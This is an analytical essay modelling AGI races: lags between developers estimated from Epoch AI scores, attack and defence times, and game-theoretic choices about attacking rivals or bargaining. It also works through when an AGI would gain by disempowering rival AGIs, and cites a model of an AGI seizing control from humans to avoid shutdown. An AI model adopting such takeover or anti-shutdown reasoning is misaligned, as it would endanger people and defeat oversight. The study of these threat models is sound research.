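Memorylessness is convenient but strange, because it means that a developer that has worked for ten years is no closer to success than one that started yesterday. No developer can be ahead before one succeeds. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983) drops this assumption. In one of its models, two firms compete, and each firm's chance of discovery depends on the total time it has spent on research. If both firms would lose money by continuing until one made the discovery, even a tiny head start for one firm keeps the other out of the race.

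For AI, that would mean the laggard never builds its system, so the lag never ends. The result may not apply to companies that earn money from each model, since they have a reason to continue even if they expect to finish second. But it shows that a race with memory can produce a single winner in a way that the exponential formula leaves out.

The exponential distribution has an SD equal to its mean, so a mean of 48 months implies an SD of 48 months, which tends to put long gaps between developers. If two developers had independent, normally distributed development times with a mean of 48 months and an SD of 12, the chance that one led the other by more than six months would be 0.72. With an SD of 6, it would be 0.48. The average date of success is the same in all three cases, so a forecast of when AGI will arrive is not enough to calculate the likely lead.

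### What breaks independence

Real developers read one another's papers, hire one another's staff and sometimes steal from one another. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, considers the extreme case in which every lab publishes its capability findings immediately. All the labs would then work from one shared frontier, and the lag would be zero however many there were. Gan adds that real releases fall well short of this, because they come late and labs keep some of their research private.

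Copying can also happen after the first success. Reinganum assumes that imitation is immediate and free, which again makes the lag zero. A delay is more realistic. If rivals can always copy the leader's system within four months, the chance of a six-month lead is zero, but leads shorter than four months are as likely as before. A leader that needs only a ten-day head start is therefore just as likely to get it.

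Alternatively, rivals might learn from the leader's success which methods work, without being able to copy the system itself. If this cut a single rival's expected remaining time from 48 months to 12, the chance of a six-month lead would fall from 0.88 to 0.61, the same drop as if three more independent developers had joined the race.

Shared breakthroughs have a similar effect even if no developer copies another. Suppose all developers are waiting for the same new type of chip, which will take 36 months on average, and each will then need an average of 12 months of separate work. Each developer's mean is still 48 months, but the wait for the chip delays everyone equally, so it cancels out of the lead, just as takeoff time cancels out of the LAD condition. Only the 12 months of separate work belong in the formula, which makes a six-month lead very unlikely with ten developers.

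The basic formula assumes that each new developer brings its own people and computers and has the same chance of success as the others. Adding developers therefore also makes the first AGI arrive sooner. The average wait is m / n, which is 24 months with two developers and less than five with ten. If developers instead share a fixed pool of talent and chips, each becomes slower as their number grows. In the table's middle row, each developer's mean time rises in proportion to the number of developers, so the first success always takes 24 months on average.

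| Assumption | Two developers | Five developers | Ten developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, each with a mean of 48 months | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.32 |
| A fixed pool of effort, divided equally | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| A shared wait of 36 months, then 12 months of separate work | 0.61 | 0.14 | 0.01 |

(Each figure is the chance that the first developer leads the next by more than six months.)

The claim that more projects mean shorter lags is much weaker if the projects compete for the same scarce resources. Splitting one large laboratory into five would do little to shorten the lag if their combined rate of success stayed the same, whereas founding four new laboratories with additional resources would shorten it much more.

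### Defeating several rivals

The formula for the lead compares the first developer only with the second. With more than two AGIs, a unipolar outcome requires the leader to defeat all its rivals, and Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give each rival j its own lag, attack time and defence time. If every rival defends itself, the leader wins outright only if

ATⱼ < LTⱼ + DTⱼ for every j,

where LTⱼ is the lag between the leader and rival j.

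An extra rival does not always make victory harder, although Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue that it does because it adds another condition of this kind. If AT and DT are the same for every rival, the nearest laggard is the hardest to beat, and a leader that can beat it can beat the rest. For example, suppose the rivals are 12, 20 and 30 days behind, an attack takes 20 days and a defence takes 10. The leader needs a head start of 10 days and has at least 12 over every rival, so adding a fourth rival 40 days behind would not make victory harder.

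Extra developers still matter in this simple case, only because they are likely to bring the nearest laggard closer to the leader. The exponential formula already includes that effect, so multiplying its answer by a further penalty for each rival would count the effect twice.

The additional conditions start to matter when the times vary. If the rival that is 30 days behind has an unusual design that takes the leader 45 days to attack, its defence will be ready on day 40 and it will survive, even though the leader defeats the two rivals closer behind it. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think a more varied population of AGIs makes a multipolar outcome more likely because rivals with different weaknesses require different attacks.

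The odds fall more slowly if the conditions tend to fail together. If the leader has a 90 per cent chance against each of five rivals and the results are independent, its chance of beating them all is 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent. If all five results depend on a single unknown, such as whether the leader is good at finding software flaws, the chance stays at 90 per cent. The true figure is probably between the two, since the leader is the attacker in every fight.

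Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's other reason is that an attacker must divide its resources. How much this matters depends on how the attacker divides them. Suppose there are five developers, each with a mean time of 48 months, and that one attack takes seven months at full strength and a defence takes one. If the leader could attack all four rivals at full strength together, it would need a six-month lead, and its chance of having one would be 0.61. If it splits its resources equally and each attack takes four times as long, it needs a 27-month lead, and the chance falls to 0.11.

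A leader could do much better by attacking its nearest rival at full strength and then moving on to the next. It would need to be more than six months ahead of the nearest rival and more than 13, 20 and 27 months ahead of the other three. The chance that the exponential race produces all four gaps is about 0.53, not far below the original 0.61. This estimate assumes that the later rivals don't speed up their defences after seeing the earlier attacks.

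A leader that fails against one rival may still destroy several others. The model counts the outcome as multipolar whether two systems survive or twenty, so the probability of a unipolar outcome doesn't show how many survive. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest using the multi-agent version to study this number, and note that disabling a few key opponents might greatly benefit an attacker even if it never gets complete control. A modeller who cares about the number of survivors should record it in each simulated run.

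## Estimating lags, attack times and defence times

Lags are much easier to estimate than attack or defence times. Developers release models on known dates and independent organisations test them, which makes it possible to work out roughly how far one developer is behind another. But no AGI has attacked another, so the evidence on attack and defence times is indirect and comes mostly from computer security.

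### Lags in earlier technology races

In chapter 5 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom lists the years in which countries reached military and space milestones, such as the fission bomb, the fusion bomb and the first satellite launch. The second country was usually a few months to a few years behind the first. The Soviet Union tested a fission bomb 49 months after the United States, in August 1949. The United States launched its first satellite less than four months after Sputnik.

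The length of a lag can depend on what counts as reaching the milestone. The United States tested a two-stage fusion bomb in November 1952. Nine months later the Soviet Union tested a simpler bomb that got some of its energy from fusion, but it didn't test a two-stage bomb until three years after the American test. Modellers have the same difficulty deciding when a second AGI exists, because rival systems may have different strengths and no single test marks the start of takeoff.

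Governments ran those races, mostly in secret. AI companies sell access to their models and hire one another's staff, so the lags between them should be shorter. Bostrom also discusses a possible "headwind" that slows the leading project. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein interpret this as an argument about the length of the lag.

### Lags between today's models

The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from more than 50 tests into one score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150.

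The lead on this index changes often. Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, and 16 more models had led by June 2026. The median time in the lead was about seven weeks. GPT-4 had led for 352 days, but no model since has led for 100 days.

Seven weeks understates the lag, because developers often overtake their own models. OpenAI released four leading models in a row in 2025 and stayed in front for seven months, although none of the four led for more than about two months. A better measure is how long a different developer takes to match the leading score, which anyone can calculate from Epoch AI's published scores and release dates. For the 12 models that took the lead between September 2024 and April 2026, the median time was 3.4 months, and the range was 16 days to just over seven months.

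Small differences in score can change these lags a lot, as the longest one shows. OpenAI's o3 scored 147.06 in April 2025, and no rival scored higher until Google's Gemini 3 Pro in November. But xAI's Grok 4 had scored 146.91 in July, less than three months after o3. The 0.15-point difference is tiny compared with the uncertainty in either score, as each has a 90 per cent interval about three points wide. Counting Grok 4 as a match would cut the lag by more than half.

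Lags between countries are longer. Every model that has led the index since 2023 came from the United States, and Epoch AI found that Chinese models were seven months behind on average, with a range of four to 14 months. A single release can shorten the lag considerably. In early July 2026 the best Chinese model was Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, at a level that American models had passed seven months before. Moonshot, another Chinese company, then released Kimi K3, which scored 157.3. American models had passed that level 4.4 months earlier, so the measured lag fell by more than a third.

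Anyone who downloads an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters are public, is another possible laggard. Epoch AI estimated that these models lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months in the first five months of 2026, up from three months in its earlier estimate. For each day, Epoch took the best open model and looked for the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better, meaning that the open model was ahead in at least 5 per cent of statistical resamples.

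The 5 per cent test favours open models, since it counts one as level even when it is probably still behind. If open models have to get a higher score outright, the lag is six months, which is probably the better input for a modeller who wants a best guess. The real lag may be longer than either figure. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers concentrate on the public ones, and closed developers don't always release their best systems.

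The lag also varies by task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly, on which open models were about seven months behind. The lag that matters for the LAD model is in the abilities needed to attack and defend, which a general index may not track well. Epoch AI also calculates scores for single domains, including cyber security, and these would be a better basis for estimating the lag wherever enough test results exist.

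### Converting a capability gap into time

If two developers released their latest models at about the same time, the dates alone reveal little about the lag between them. The difference in scores can help if the index rises at a steady rate:

lag in months = 12 × gap in points / points gained per year.

Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 167 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 165. The models came out two days apart, but Anthropic would need about 12 × 2 / 15 = 1.6 months to reach 167 if it kept improving at the usual rate.

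A gap this small may not be real. The leading scores in mid-2026 had 90 per cent intervals of about three points either way, or about two and a half months of progress. The two models tied on a separate index (Artificial Analysis, 2026). A modeller should treat the lag between them as anything from zero to a few months, and their order as uncertain.

Converting points to months gives sensible answers for larger gaps. Kimi K3 was 5.2 points behind the leading American model when it came out. At 14 points a year, the rate that Epoch AI measures from September 2024, that gap is 4.4 months, the same as the lag calculated from release dates. The open models' average gap of eight points converts to 6.4 months at 15 points a year, close to the stricter estimate of six months.

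But the choice of index can roughly double the estimated lag. The Chinese open model GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) used the Artificial Analysis index to calculate that it matched an OpenAI model from 3.4 months earlier. On Epoch AI's index, GLM-5.2 scored 152.0, a level that Gemini 3 Pro had passed almost seven months earlier.

All the lags based on dates measure the time since the leader was where the laggard is now, but the LAD model requires the time until the laggard reaches where the leader is now. For example, GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index when the best closed model scored 60, so its lag in the LAD model is the time its developer takes from then to reach 60. The two measures are equal only if the laggard takes as long as the leader did to make the same progress.

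### Unreleased systems

Public release dates can be misleading because developers may hold finished systems back for different lengths of time. The lag between the systems' completion is

public lag + leader's delay − laggard's delay.

For example, suppose a laggard releases a model four months after the leader releases one of equal ability. If both kept their models private for the same length of time, the true lag was also four months. If the leader kept its model private for five months and the laggard for one, the true lag was eight months. If the leader waited one month and the laggard five, there was no lag.

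AI developers sometimes have a capability before they release it publicly. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its Claude Mythos Preview could find software vulnerabilities by itself. Selected partners had already been using it to find and fix bugs before any public release. Estimates of Anthropic's progress based on its public models would therefore have dated it too late.

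In the LAD model, holding back a finished AGI lengthens its takeoff and leaves the lag unchanged. But takeoff could end long before any customer has access to the AGI, because the AGI might start pursuing its goals autonomously on its developer's own computers, by accident or through its own efforts. If public release did mark the end of takeoff, a modeller could use the public dates without correcting them, because the gap between two release dates would be LT + TT₂ − TT₁, which is the whole head start when takeoff times differ.

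### Lags once AI speeds up AI research

The same gap in points now represents less time than it used to. Before April 2024, the best score rose by about eight points a year, so an eight-point gap represented about a year of progress. At the current rate, it represents about six months.

If AI systems take over much of the work of AI research, the effect on the lag will depend on who has access to them. Suppose the laggard needs four months at its ordinary pace to reach the leader's current level, and the leader's new system makes research four times as fast. If the laggard can buy access to that system, it needs one month. If the leader keeps the system to itself, the laggard still needs four months, during which the leader makes as much progress as it would once have made in 16. That extra progress matters mainly if an attack's success depends on relative capability.

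A more basic reason to distrust today's figures is that they compare models that all fall short of AGI, and the index has no score at which AGI begins. Two companies could have equal scores while only one is close to solving whatever problem remains. The lag between them would then depend on how long the other takes to solve it, which might be a week or several years.

### Does an attack take longer than a defence?

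Conflict researchers call the relative ease of attacking and defending the "offence-defence balance". Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue that in computer security the balance favours attackers, at least when both sides invest little. They take the rest of their argument from a 2019 paper by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, who held that investment by both sides can favour attack at first and defence later.

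Suppose a system has 20 flaws, and the attacker and the defender each search for them. The defender fixes every flaw it finds, so the attacker needs one that the defender missed. If each side independently has a probability p of finding any given flaw, the chance that the attacker finds it and the defender doesn't is p(1 − p). The chance that the attacker has at least one usable flaw is therefore

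1 − (1 − p(1 − p))²⁰.

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Chance that the attacker has a usable flaw |
|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 18 per cent |
| 5 per cent | 62 per cent |
| 50 per cent | Over 99 per cent |
| 95 per cent | 62 per cent |
| 99 per cent | 18 per cent |

More searching helps the attacker in the top half of the table because the two sides are unlikely to find the same flaws. In the bottom half, the defender has fixed almost everything, so more searching helps the defender.

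Very capable AI systems might search thoroughly enough to reach the bottom half of the table. Attackers and defenders using similar systems would also tend to find the same flaws, which helps the defender further. But the LAD model needs durations, and the table doesn't include search times. Suppose the time to find each of the 20 flaws is exponentially distributed with mean m. The attacker finds its first flaw after m/20 on average, while the defender needs m(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/20), or about 3.6m, to find all 20. With equal effort, a complete defence therefore takes about 72 times as long as finding one flaw.

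This seems to strongly support DT being greater than AT, but it depends on two doubtful assumptions. The first is that a single flaw is enough to disable a rival permanently. A well-defended AGI might run in several places behind several layers of security, so an attacker would need many flaws and would have to exploit them unnoticed. The second is that the defender starts from nothing and has to find every flaw. Human engineers may have fixed most of them before takeoff ends, and the defender could disconnect its most vulnerable machines.

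Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein reach the same conclusion more directly. They take an advantage for offence to mean that investment affects attack time (AT) more than defence time (DT), and infer that DT is greater than AT, which doesn't follow. If extra investment cut attack time from 100 days to 50 and defence time from 40 days to 30, it would help the attacker more, but the defence would still be quicker.

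Rebecca Slayton, who studies technology and international security, doubts that cyberspace has any overall balance between offence and defence. She argued in 2017 that the balance depends on each side's skills and organisation, and that attackers had succeeded largely because defenders managed their systems badly. She also estimated that Stuxnet, the cyberattack that damaged Iranian nuclear equipment, very likely cost the attackers far more than it cost the defenders. She measured cost, not time, so her estimate doesn't show that attacks are slower. But if she is right that organisation matters, evidence from poorly defended companies is a bad guide to an AGI that expects an attack and can reorganise its own defences.

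### What recent evidence shows about speed

Tests of AI systems' hacking ability mostly record whether a system succeeds, not how long it takes. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent without its safeguards, compared with 78.5 per cent for the company's previous model. On a similar test, ExploitGym, the success rate rose from 30.3 to 42.4 per cent, and Astra produced substantially less text to get there. Producing less text usually takes less time and money, so this is some evidence that attacks are getting quicker, but it doesn't show how long they take.

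Neither test comes close to measuring AT. Both start from a flaw that somebody else has found and end once the attack code works. AT also includes the time needed to find flaws, plan how to use them and permanently disempower a rival. Most importantly, the target in the LAD model is another AGI that is trying to defend itself. A score of 100 per cent against known flaws is compatible with an AT of a day or of several years.

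METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, publishes "time horizons", which describe the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. A horizon of 16 hours doesn't mean that the model needs 16 hours, so time horizons can't substitute for measurements of how long a model takes.

Attacks that involve the physical world could be much slower than cyberattacks. In an essay summarised in *The Epoch Brief*, JS Denain and Anson Ho argue that predictions about AI and nanotechnology often consider how capable the AI will be but not how hard nanotechnology is to build. If the only way to disable a rival permanently were to build new machines or seize its data centres, attack time might depend more on factories and transport than on how fast the attacker thinks.

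Epoch AI counted about 1,500 serious software flaws that 21 notable organisations disclosed in June 2026, more than 3.5 times the highest monthly total before the release of Claude Mythos. Its researchers think AI caused much of the rise. If engineers fix these flaws before an AGI exists, DT should be shorter.

The size of the effect depends on how many flaws remain, which nobody knows. If the 21 organisations' software had 2,000 serious flaws, finding 1,500 of them would put defenders well into the range where more searching by both sides helps them. If it had 100,000, defenders would have found 1.5 per cent, and more searching by both sides would mainly help attackers. Disclosing a flaw also doesn't fix it, and until users install the repair, attackers may learn from the announcement where to look.

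### Choosing the inputs

The evidence supports a fairly informative range for the lag but only very wide ranges for attack and defence times. For leading developers, a lag of two weeks to 18 months is defensible. The lower end is close to the shortest waits on Epoch AI's index. The upper end is longer than the year GPT-4 spent in the lead, to allow for unreleased systems and for a leader that keeps its best research tools to itself.

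A range of one day to two years is defensible for both AT and DT. One day allows for an attack that uses flaws the AGI already knows about, or a defence that engineers had almost finished before takeoff. Two years allows for an attack that needs new hardware, or a defence that has to replace most of the software it runs on. The attacks and defences that Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein describe take a few days, which is near the fast end of this range.

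Giving attack time (AT) and defence time (DT) the same range means assuming that each is equally likely to be the longer. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein provisionally think that DT probably exceeds AT. The calculation with 20 flaws supports this view, but earlier patching and the need to disable a rival permanently are reasons to doubt it. Neither side has measured either duration, so a modeller should also try ranges that favour attack and ranges that favour defence.

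A lognormal distribution suits ranges this wide better than a bell curve does. If the modeller is 90 per cent confident that a duration lies between a and b, and thinks it equally likely to fall below a or above b, the median is √(ab) and the standard deviation of the duration's natural logarithm is ln(b/a) / 3.29. For a range of one day to two years, the median is 27 days and the log standard deviation is 2.0. For two weeks to 18 months, the median is about three months, close to the 3.4 months observed between developers, and the log standard deviation is 1.1.

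The modeller should also draw attack time (AT) and defence time (DT) with a positive correlation, because independent draws would produce many simulated races in which an attack takes a day and a defence takes a year, or the reverse.

The table has three rows for the lag because the right row depends on who is competing. The table's ranges are judgements about the evidence, not statistical estimates.

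| Parameter | Best evidence | Defensible range | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| LT, leading developers | Rivals took a median of 3.4 months to match the top score on Epoch AI's index | 2 weeks to 18 months | Developers may have better systems that they haven't released |
| LT, United States and China | Seven months on average since 2023, with extremes of four and 14 | 3 to 18 months | A single release can change the figure by months |
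| LT, closed and open-weight models | Four months on average in early 2026, or six on a stricter test | 3 to 12 months | Open models do worse on private tests |
| AT | Tests of whether AI systems can exploit known software flaws | 1 day to 2 years | No test involves permanently disabling a rival that defends itself |
| DT | The rise in disclosed software flaws in 2026, and arguments about the offence-defence balance | 1 day to 2 years | Nobody knows how many flaws remain or how complete a defence must be |

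## Adding the choice to attack, defend or do neither

The rule AT < LT + DT gives the conditions under which an attack would succeed, but the leader may still choose not to attack. It may not know whether the condition holds, it may have a lot to lose if the attack fails, or it may do nearly as well by living alongside its rival. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore build further versions of the LAD model in which each system picks the action with the highest expected utility. Utility measures how much a system values an outcome, and expected utility is the average utility of an action's possible outcomes, weighted by how likely the system thinks each one is.

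### The leader's threshold

The simplest of these versions keeps the roles fixed, so only the leader can attack and only the laggard can defend. Let p be the leader's own estimate of its chance of victory. It wins if its attack comes before the laggard's defence, or if the laggard never prepares one. Attacking is the better choice if

p × u(victory) + (1 − p) × u(failure) > u(no attack),

which rearranges to

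p > [u(no attack) − u(failure)] / [u(victory) − u(failure)].

The table uses invented utilities, with victory worth 100 and no attack worth 60.

| Value of a failed attack | Chance of victory needed | Does a leader with a believed chance of 0.92 attack? |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.20 | Yes |
| 0 | 0.60 | Yes |
| −500 | 0.93 | No |

If the leader believes its chance of success is 0.92, the odds are 11.5 to 1, so the risk of failure deters it only if it would lose more than 11.5 times as much from failure as it would gain from victory. Here it would gain 40 from victory, so it would have to lose more than 460 from failure, which means failure has to be worth less than −400.

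*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies similar reasoning to a nuclear first strike. The more destruction a failed strike would cause, the larger the prize must be to justify striking. The paper argues that this deterrence fails in a race to AGI, because the winner would dominate its rival so completely that nobody could retaliate. That is a good reason to think a successful attacker would go unpunished, but in the LAD model an attack fails only against a rival with a working defence, and such a rival may well be able to retaliate.

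### How good is peace?

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein conclude that attackers will almost always attack and defenders will almost always defend, unless failure carries a substantial penalty. For the attacker, this rests on the ranking

u(victory) ≫ u(no attack) > u(failure).

They expect victory to be far better than peace because a rival left alone will hinder the leader, and may one day overtake it and attack. They rank failure below peace because a failed attack wastes resources and may lead to sanctions or retaliation. If failure were no worse than peace, any chance of victory would justify an attack.

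The penalty needed to deter an attack depends on how much better victory is than peace. Suppose peace is worth 98 instead of 60, so victory is worth only 2 more. If a failed attack is worth 70, which is 28 less than peace, the threshold is 0.93. That penalty of 28 is enough to deter this leader, whereas the leader in the table needed one of more than 460. "Almost always" is therefore too strong unless the modeller has reason to think peace is much worse than victory.

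A model of a different conflict gives one way to estimate the value of peace. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, works out when an AGI would gain by seizing control from humans who might shut it down. The system earns the same reward in every period but multiplies its value by a discount factor γ for each period it has to wait. If the chance of a shutdown is s per period, the value of cooperating, as a share of the value of a future with no such danger, is

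(1 − γ) / (1 − γ(1 − s)).

Saklakov does not prove anything about conflicts between AGIs, but the same formula works if the danger is a later attack by a rival. If victory is worth 100 and the danger is 1 per cent per period, peace is worth about 50 when γ is 0.99 and about 92 when γ is 0.9. A patient leader, with a higher γ, has much more to gain from attacking than an impatient one, even if they face the same rival and the same odds.

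### The laggard's choice

Let a be the laggard's estimate of the chance that the leader attacks, and q its estimate of the chance that a defence would be ready in time. Assuming the attack and the defence's readiness are independent, the laggard survives with probability 1 − a(1 − q) if it defends and 1 − a if it doesn't, so defending adds aq to its chance of survival.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein rank survival far above destruction and treat it as about equally good with or without a defence. They say the laggard therefore defends whenever q is above zero, though strictly the chance of an attack, a, must be above zero too. They also say that the decision depends more on q than on a, but this doesn't follow, because doubling either one doubles the benefit of defending.

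The chance of an attack matters a great deal if defending uses up resources. Suppose survival is worth 100 without a defence and 95 with one, and destruction is worth 0. Let q be 8 per cent, the most that the figure of 0.92 allows. If the laggard thinks an attack has a 50 per cent chance, defending is worth 0.54 × 95 = 51.3 and not defending is worth 50, so it defends. If it puts the chance at 10 per cent, defending is worth 86.3 and not defending is worth 90, so it doesn't. The two options are equal at about 40 per cent. A laggard whose defence would probably fail therefore defends only if it thinks an attack is likely enough, and if it doesn't defend, the leader can win easily.

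The outcome is unipolar if the leader attacks and either AT < LT + DT or the laggard doesn't defend. Let A be the probability that the leader attacks, D the probability that the laggard defends and w the probability that AT < LT + DT. If these are independent,

P(unipolar) = A × [1 − D(1 − w)].

With A at 0.8, D at 0.9 and w at 0.92, the answer is 0.74. These are the modeller's probabilities, which may differ from what the AI systems believe.

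It is risky to assume that the leader's decision to attack is independent of whether the attack would succeed, because a well-informed leader will attack in exactly the cases where it would win. If the leader can measure all three durations and the laggard always defends, the probability of a unipolar outcome is 0.92, the same as if the leader attacked automatically, however terrible failure would be. A penalty for failure prevents only attacks whose outcome the leader is unsure of.

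### When either system can attack

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein next let both systems choose between attacking, defending and pursuing other goals. If the laggard attacks and the leader defends, the attack comes at LT + TT + AT and the defence is ready at TT + DT. The laggard wins only if

AT + LT < DT.

If the laggard is 30 days behind and its attack takes 20 days, it can win against a leader that defends only if the defence takes more than 50 days. The laggard can also win if the leader neither attacks nor defends. But if the leader attacks, it strikes first, and a laggard that has spent its time preparing an attack has no defence. Attacking therefore makes sense for the laggard only if it is very confident that the leader won't attack.

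They think the leader is unlikely to use its new option to defend. They rank victory as the best outcome and destruction as the worst. Peace without having to mount a defence comes second, and a successful defence and a failed attack are a little lower and roughly equal. The worst result of attacking is therefore about as good as the best result of defending, so attacking looks like the obvious choice.

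This argument works only if a failed attack does the leader little harm. Suppose a failed attack has a utility of −500 and a successful defence has a utility of 55. A leader with a 0.92 chance of victory then gets an expected utility of 52 from attacking, so it does better to defend if it is sure its defence will be ready in time.

The option of defending also weakens one of the leader's reasons for wanting victory, the fear that a rival might overtake it and attack. In this model, a completed defence defeats every later attack, and the leader can finish one before the laggard strikes unless DT is greater than AT + LT. A leader with a defence therefore doesn't need victory to be safe. Victory would give it only what the rival would otherwise use or obstruct, and how much that is worth depends on the leader's goals.

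### Not knowing who is ahead

Real AGIs might not know whether they are leading, especially if developers keep their systems secret. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein represent this "positional uncertainty" with a relative lag, which is positive if a system started takeoff before its rival and negative if it started after. In their example, a system that is certain the gap is six months but only 50 per cent confident that it is ahead gives a probability of 0.5 each to relative lags of +6 and −6 months. A system can defeat a rival that defends only if AT is less than DT plus the relative lag.

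Suppose an attack takes two months and a defence takes one. If the system is ahead, it wins, because 2 is less than 7. If it is behind, it can't win against a rival that defends, because 2 is more than −5. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue that a system that is behind will lean towards defence, because its attack is less likely to succeed and it is more likely to be attacked.

The greater danger of an attack doesn't strengthen the case for defending in this example. If the system is behind and its rival attacks, the attack comes four months before the system finishes takeoff, so no defence could be ready. A defence can save a laggard only if AT is greater than LT + DT. In that case the leader couldn't beat a defended rival even if it knew it was ahead.

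Uncertainty about its position lowers a system's expected chance of victory compared with knowing it is ahead, but this prevents an attack only if failure is bad enough. If victory is worth 100, peace 60 and failure 0, the system needs a 60 per cent chance of winning to justify attacking, so at 50 per cent it defends. If failure is worth 50, it needs only 20 per cent, so it attacks. A system that knew it was ahead would attack in both cases.

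Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's formulas leave out the evidence a system gains by surviving takeoff. In this example, a hostile leader would already have destroyed a system that was behind, so one that finishes takeoff intact is more likely to be ahead. Suppose leaders attack half the time. Out of 100 systems, 50 are ahead and 50 are behind, but only 25 of those behind survive to the end of takeoff. A survivor's chance of being ahead is therefore 50/75, or 67 per cent, which is high enough for it to attack even if failure is worth 0. If leaders attack only a fifth of the time, the chance is 56 per cent and the survivor defends.

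Expectations could therefore be self-fulfilling. If AGIs expect one another to hold back, they can infer little about their position from having survived, so they defend. When they expect attacks, each survivor concludes that it must be first and attacks. A modeller who uses a figure of 50 per cent should decide whether it is the system's belief before or after it accounts for its own survival.

### More rivals

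Extra rivals affect a system's incentives as well as the timing conditions for total victory. If six AGIs know nothing about their order, each has about a 17 per cent chance of being first, which is below the 20 per cent that an attacker needs even when failure is worth 50. Failure may also be worth less, because attacking one rival could lead to sanctions from all the others.

Defending becomes more attractive at the same time. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, one completed defence works against every attacker, and a system with more rivals is more likely to need one. If each rival has an independent 10 per cent chance of attacking, the chance of at least one attack is 10 per cent with one rival and 61 per cent with nine. The laggard in the earlier example, which defended only if it thought the chance of an attack was above 40 per cent, would defend if it had nine such rivals but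 not if it had one.

Two things could weaken this effect. First, the model gives an attacker the same utility whether it disables all but one of its rivals or none of them. If partial victories are valuable in reality, a system might attack even when total victory is unlikely. Second, a large number of competitors could make peace less valuable by leaving each with fewer resources.

### The case against bargaining

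All these versions still assume that the systems can't make a deal. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) gives the example of two states that have to divide $100. Either can start a war that costs each state $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is worth $30 to each state, so both are better off with any split that gives each more than $30.

More generally, suppose side A would win a war with probability p, and the war would do damage worth a share c_A of the prize to A and c_B to B. If neither side likes or dislikes risk for its own sake, both prefer any deal that gives A a share between p − c_A and p + c_B to war. Fearon asks why rational states would ever fail to find such a deal.

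One reason bargaining can fail is private information. If both states are sure they would win, each demands at least $80 and no split is possible. Sharing what they know honestly would solve this, but each can get a better deal by exaggerating its strength. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes the same problem for AI agents that are unsure about one another's capabilities and aims, where asking for more increases the risk of a refusal and sometimes of an avoidable fight. Proving an advantage may also mean losing it, since an AGI that showed it could break into a rival's computers might have to reveal the flaw that the rival needed to fix.

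Another answer is a lack of trust. Fearon compares the two sides to gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, but who would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can rely on a promise. A peaceful settlement can enforce itself only if the advantage of striking first is smaller than the combined cost of war:

p_f − p_s < c_A + c_B,

where p_f is A's chance of winning if it attacks first and p_s is its chance if B does. Two AGIs without defences are an extreme case. Whichever attacks first is certain to win, so the left side is 1, and peace is stable only if war would cost the two of them more than everything they are fighting over. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages have ruled out peace in this way in real crises, even in July 1914, so the history of war may be a poor guide here.

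Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think AGIs would face both obstacles unless their designers had deliberately given them a drive to tell the truth and keep their word. They add that any concession from the laggard could make matters worse by strengthening the leader for a later attack.

Fearon's account of preventive war suggests another reason for the leader to strike early. A declining power may attack a rising one to avoid the terms it would have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect the other side to attack. In the LAD model, the leader's advantage disappears as soon as the laggard completes a defence. A leader with a secure defence of its own might still attack before then, because it would otherwise have to share resources with a rival it could no longer threaten.

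Even a bargain might not produce a multipolar outcome. If the leader is certain to win and would lose the equivalent of 2 per cent of the prize by attacking, it will reject any deal that leaves the laggard more than 2 per cent. The laggard might survive, but it would hardly have enough power to check the leader. Goldstein makes a related point about conflict between AI and people in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*: strategic models of war stop being useful when one side is so much stronger that it would lose almost nothing by fighting.

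### What could make peace stable

Trade could keep the peace without any promises if it made peace valuable enough. If victory is worth 100 and failure 0, a leader with a 0.92 chance of victory holds back if peace is worth more than 92. A leader that is certain to win holds back only if peace is worth more than victory. This could happen if the rival made something that the leader couldn't make and would lose by attacking. It is less likely if the winner could take over the rival's computers and copy its skills.

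The other possibility is a promise that a system can't break. The standard test is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual betrayal. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) explains that an unconditional promise to cooperate doesn't solve the dilemma, since the other player can exploit it, but a promise to cooperate if the other player does can be enough.

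Software may be better than people at making such promises. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) describes theoretical work in which programs that can read one another's code cooperate fully even if they meet only once. Early versions were brittle because the programs' code had to match exactly. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) adds that revealing source code may be impractical. Revealing it could also be dangerous for AGIs that might attack each other through software flaws.

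A deal also needs two parties. The middle of the ranges suggested earlier gives a typical lag of about three months and an attack time of about a month, so the leader could attack before the laggard finished takeoff. At that point, the leader could negotiate only with the laggard's developer or government.

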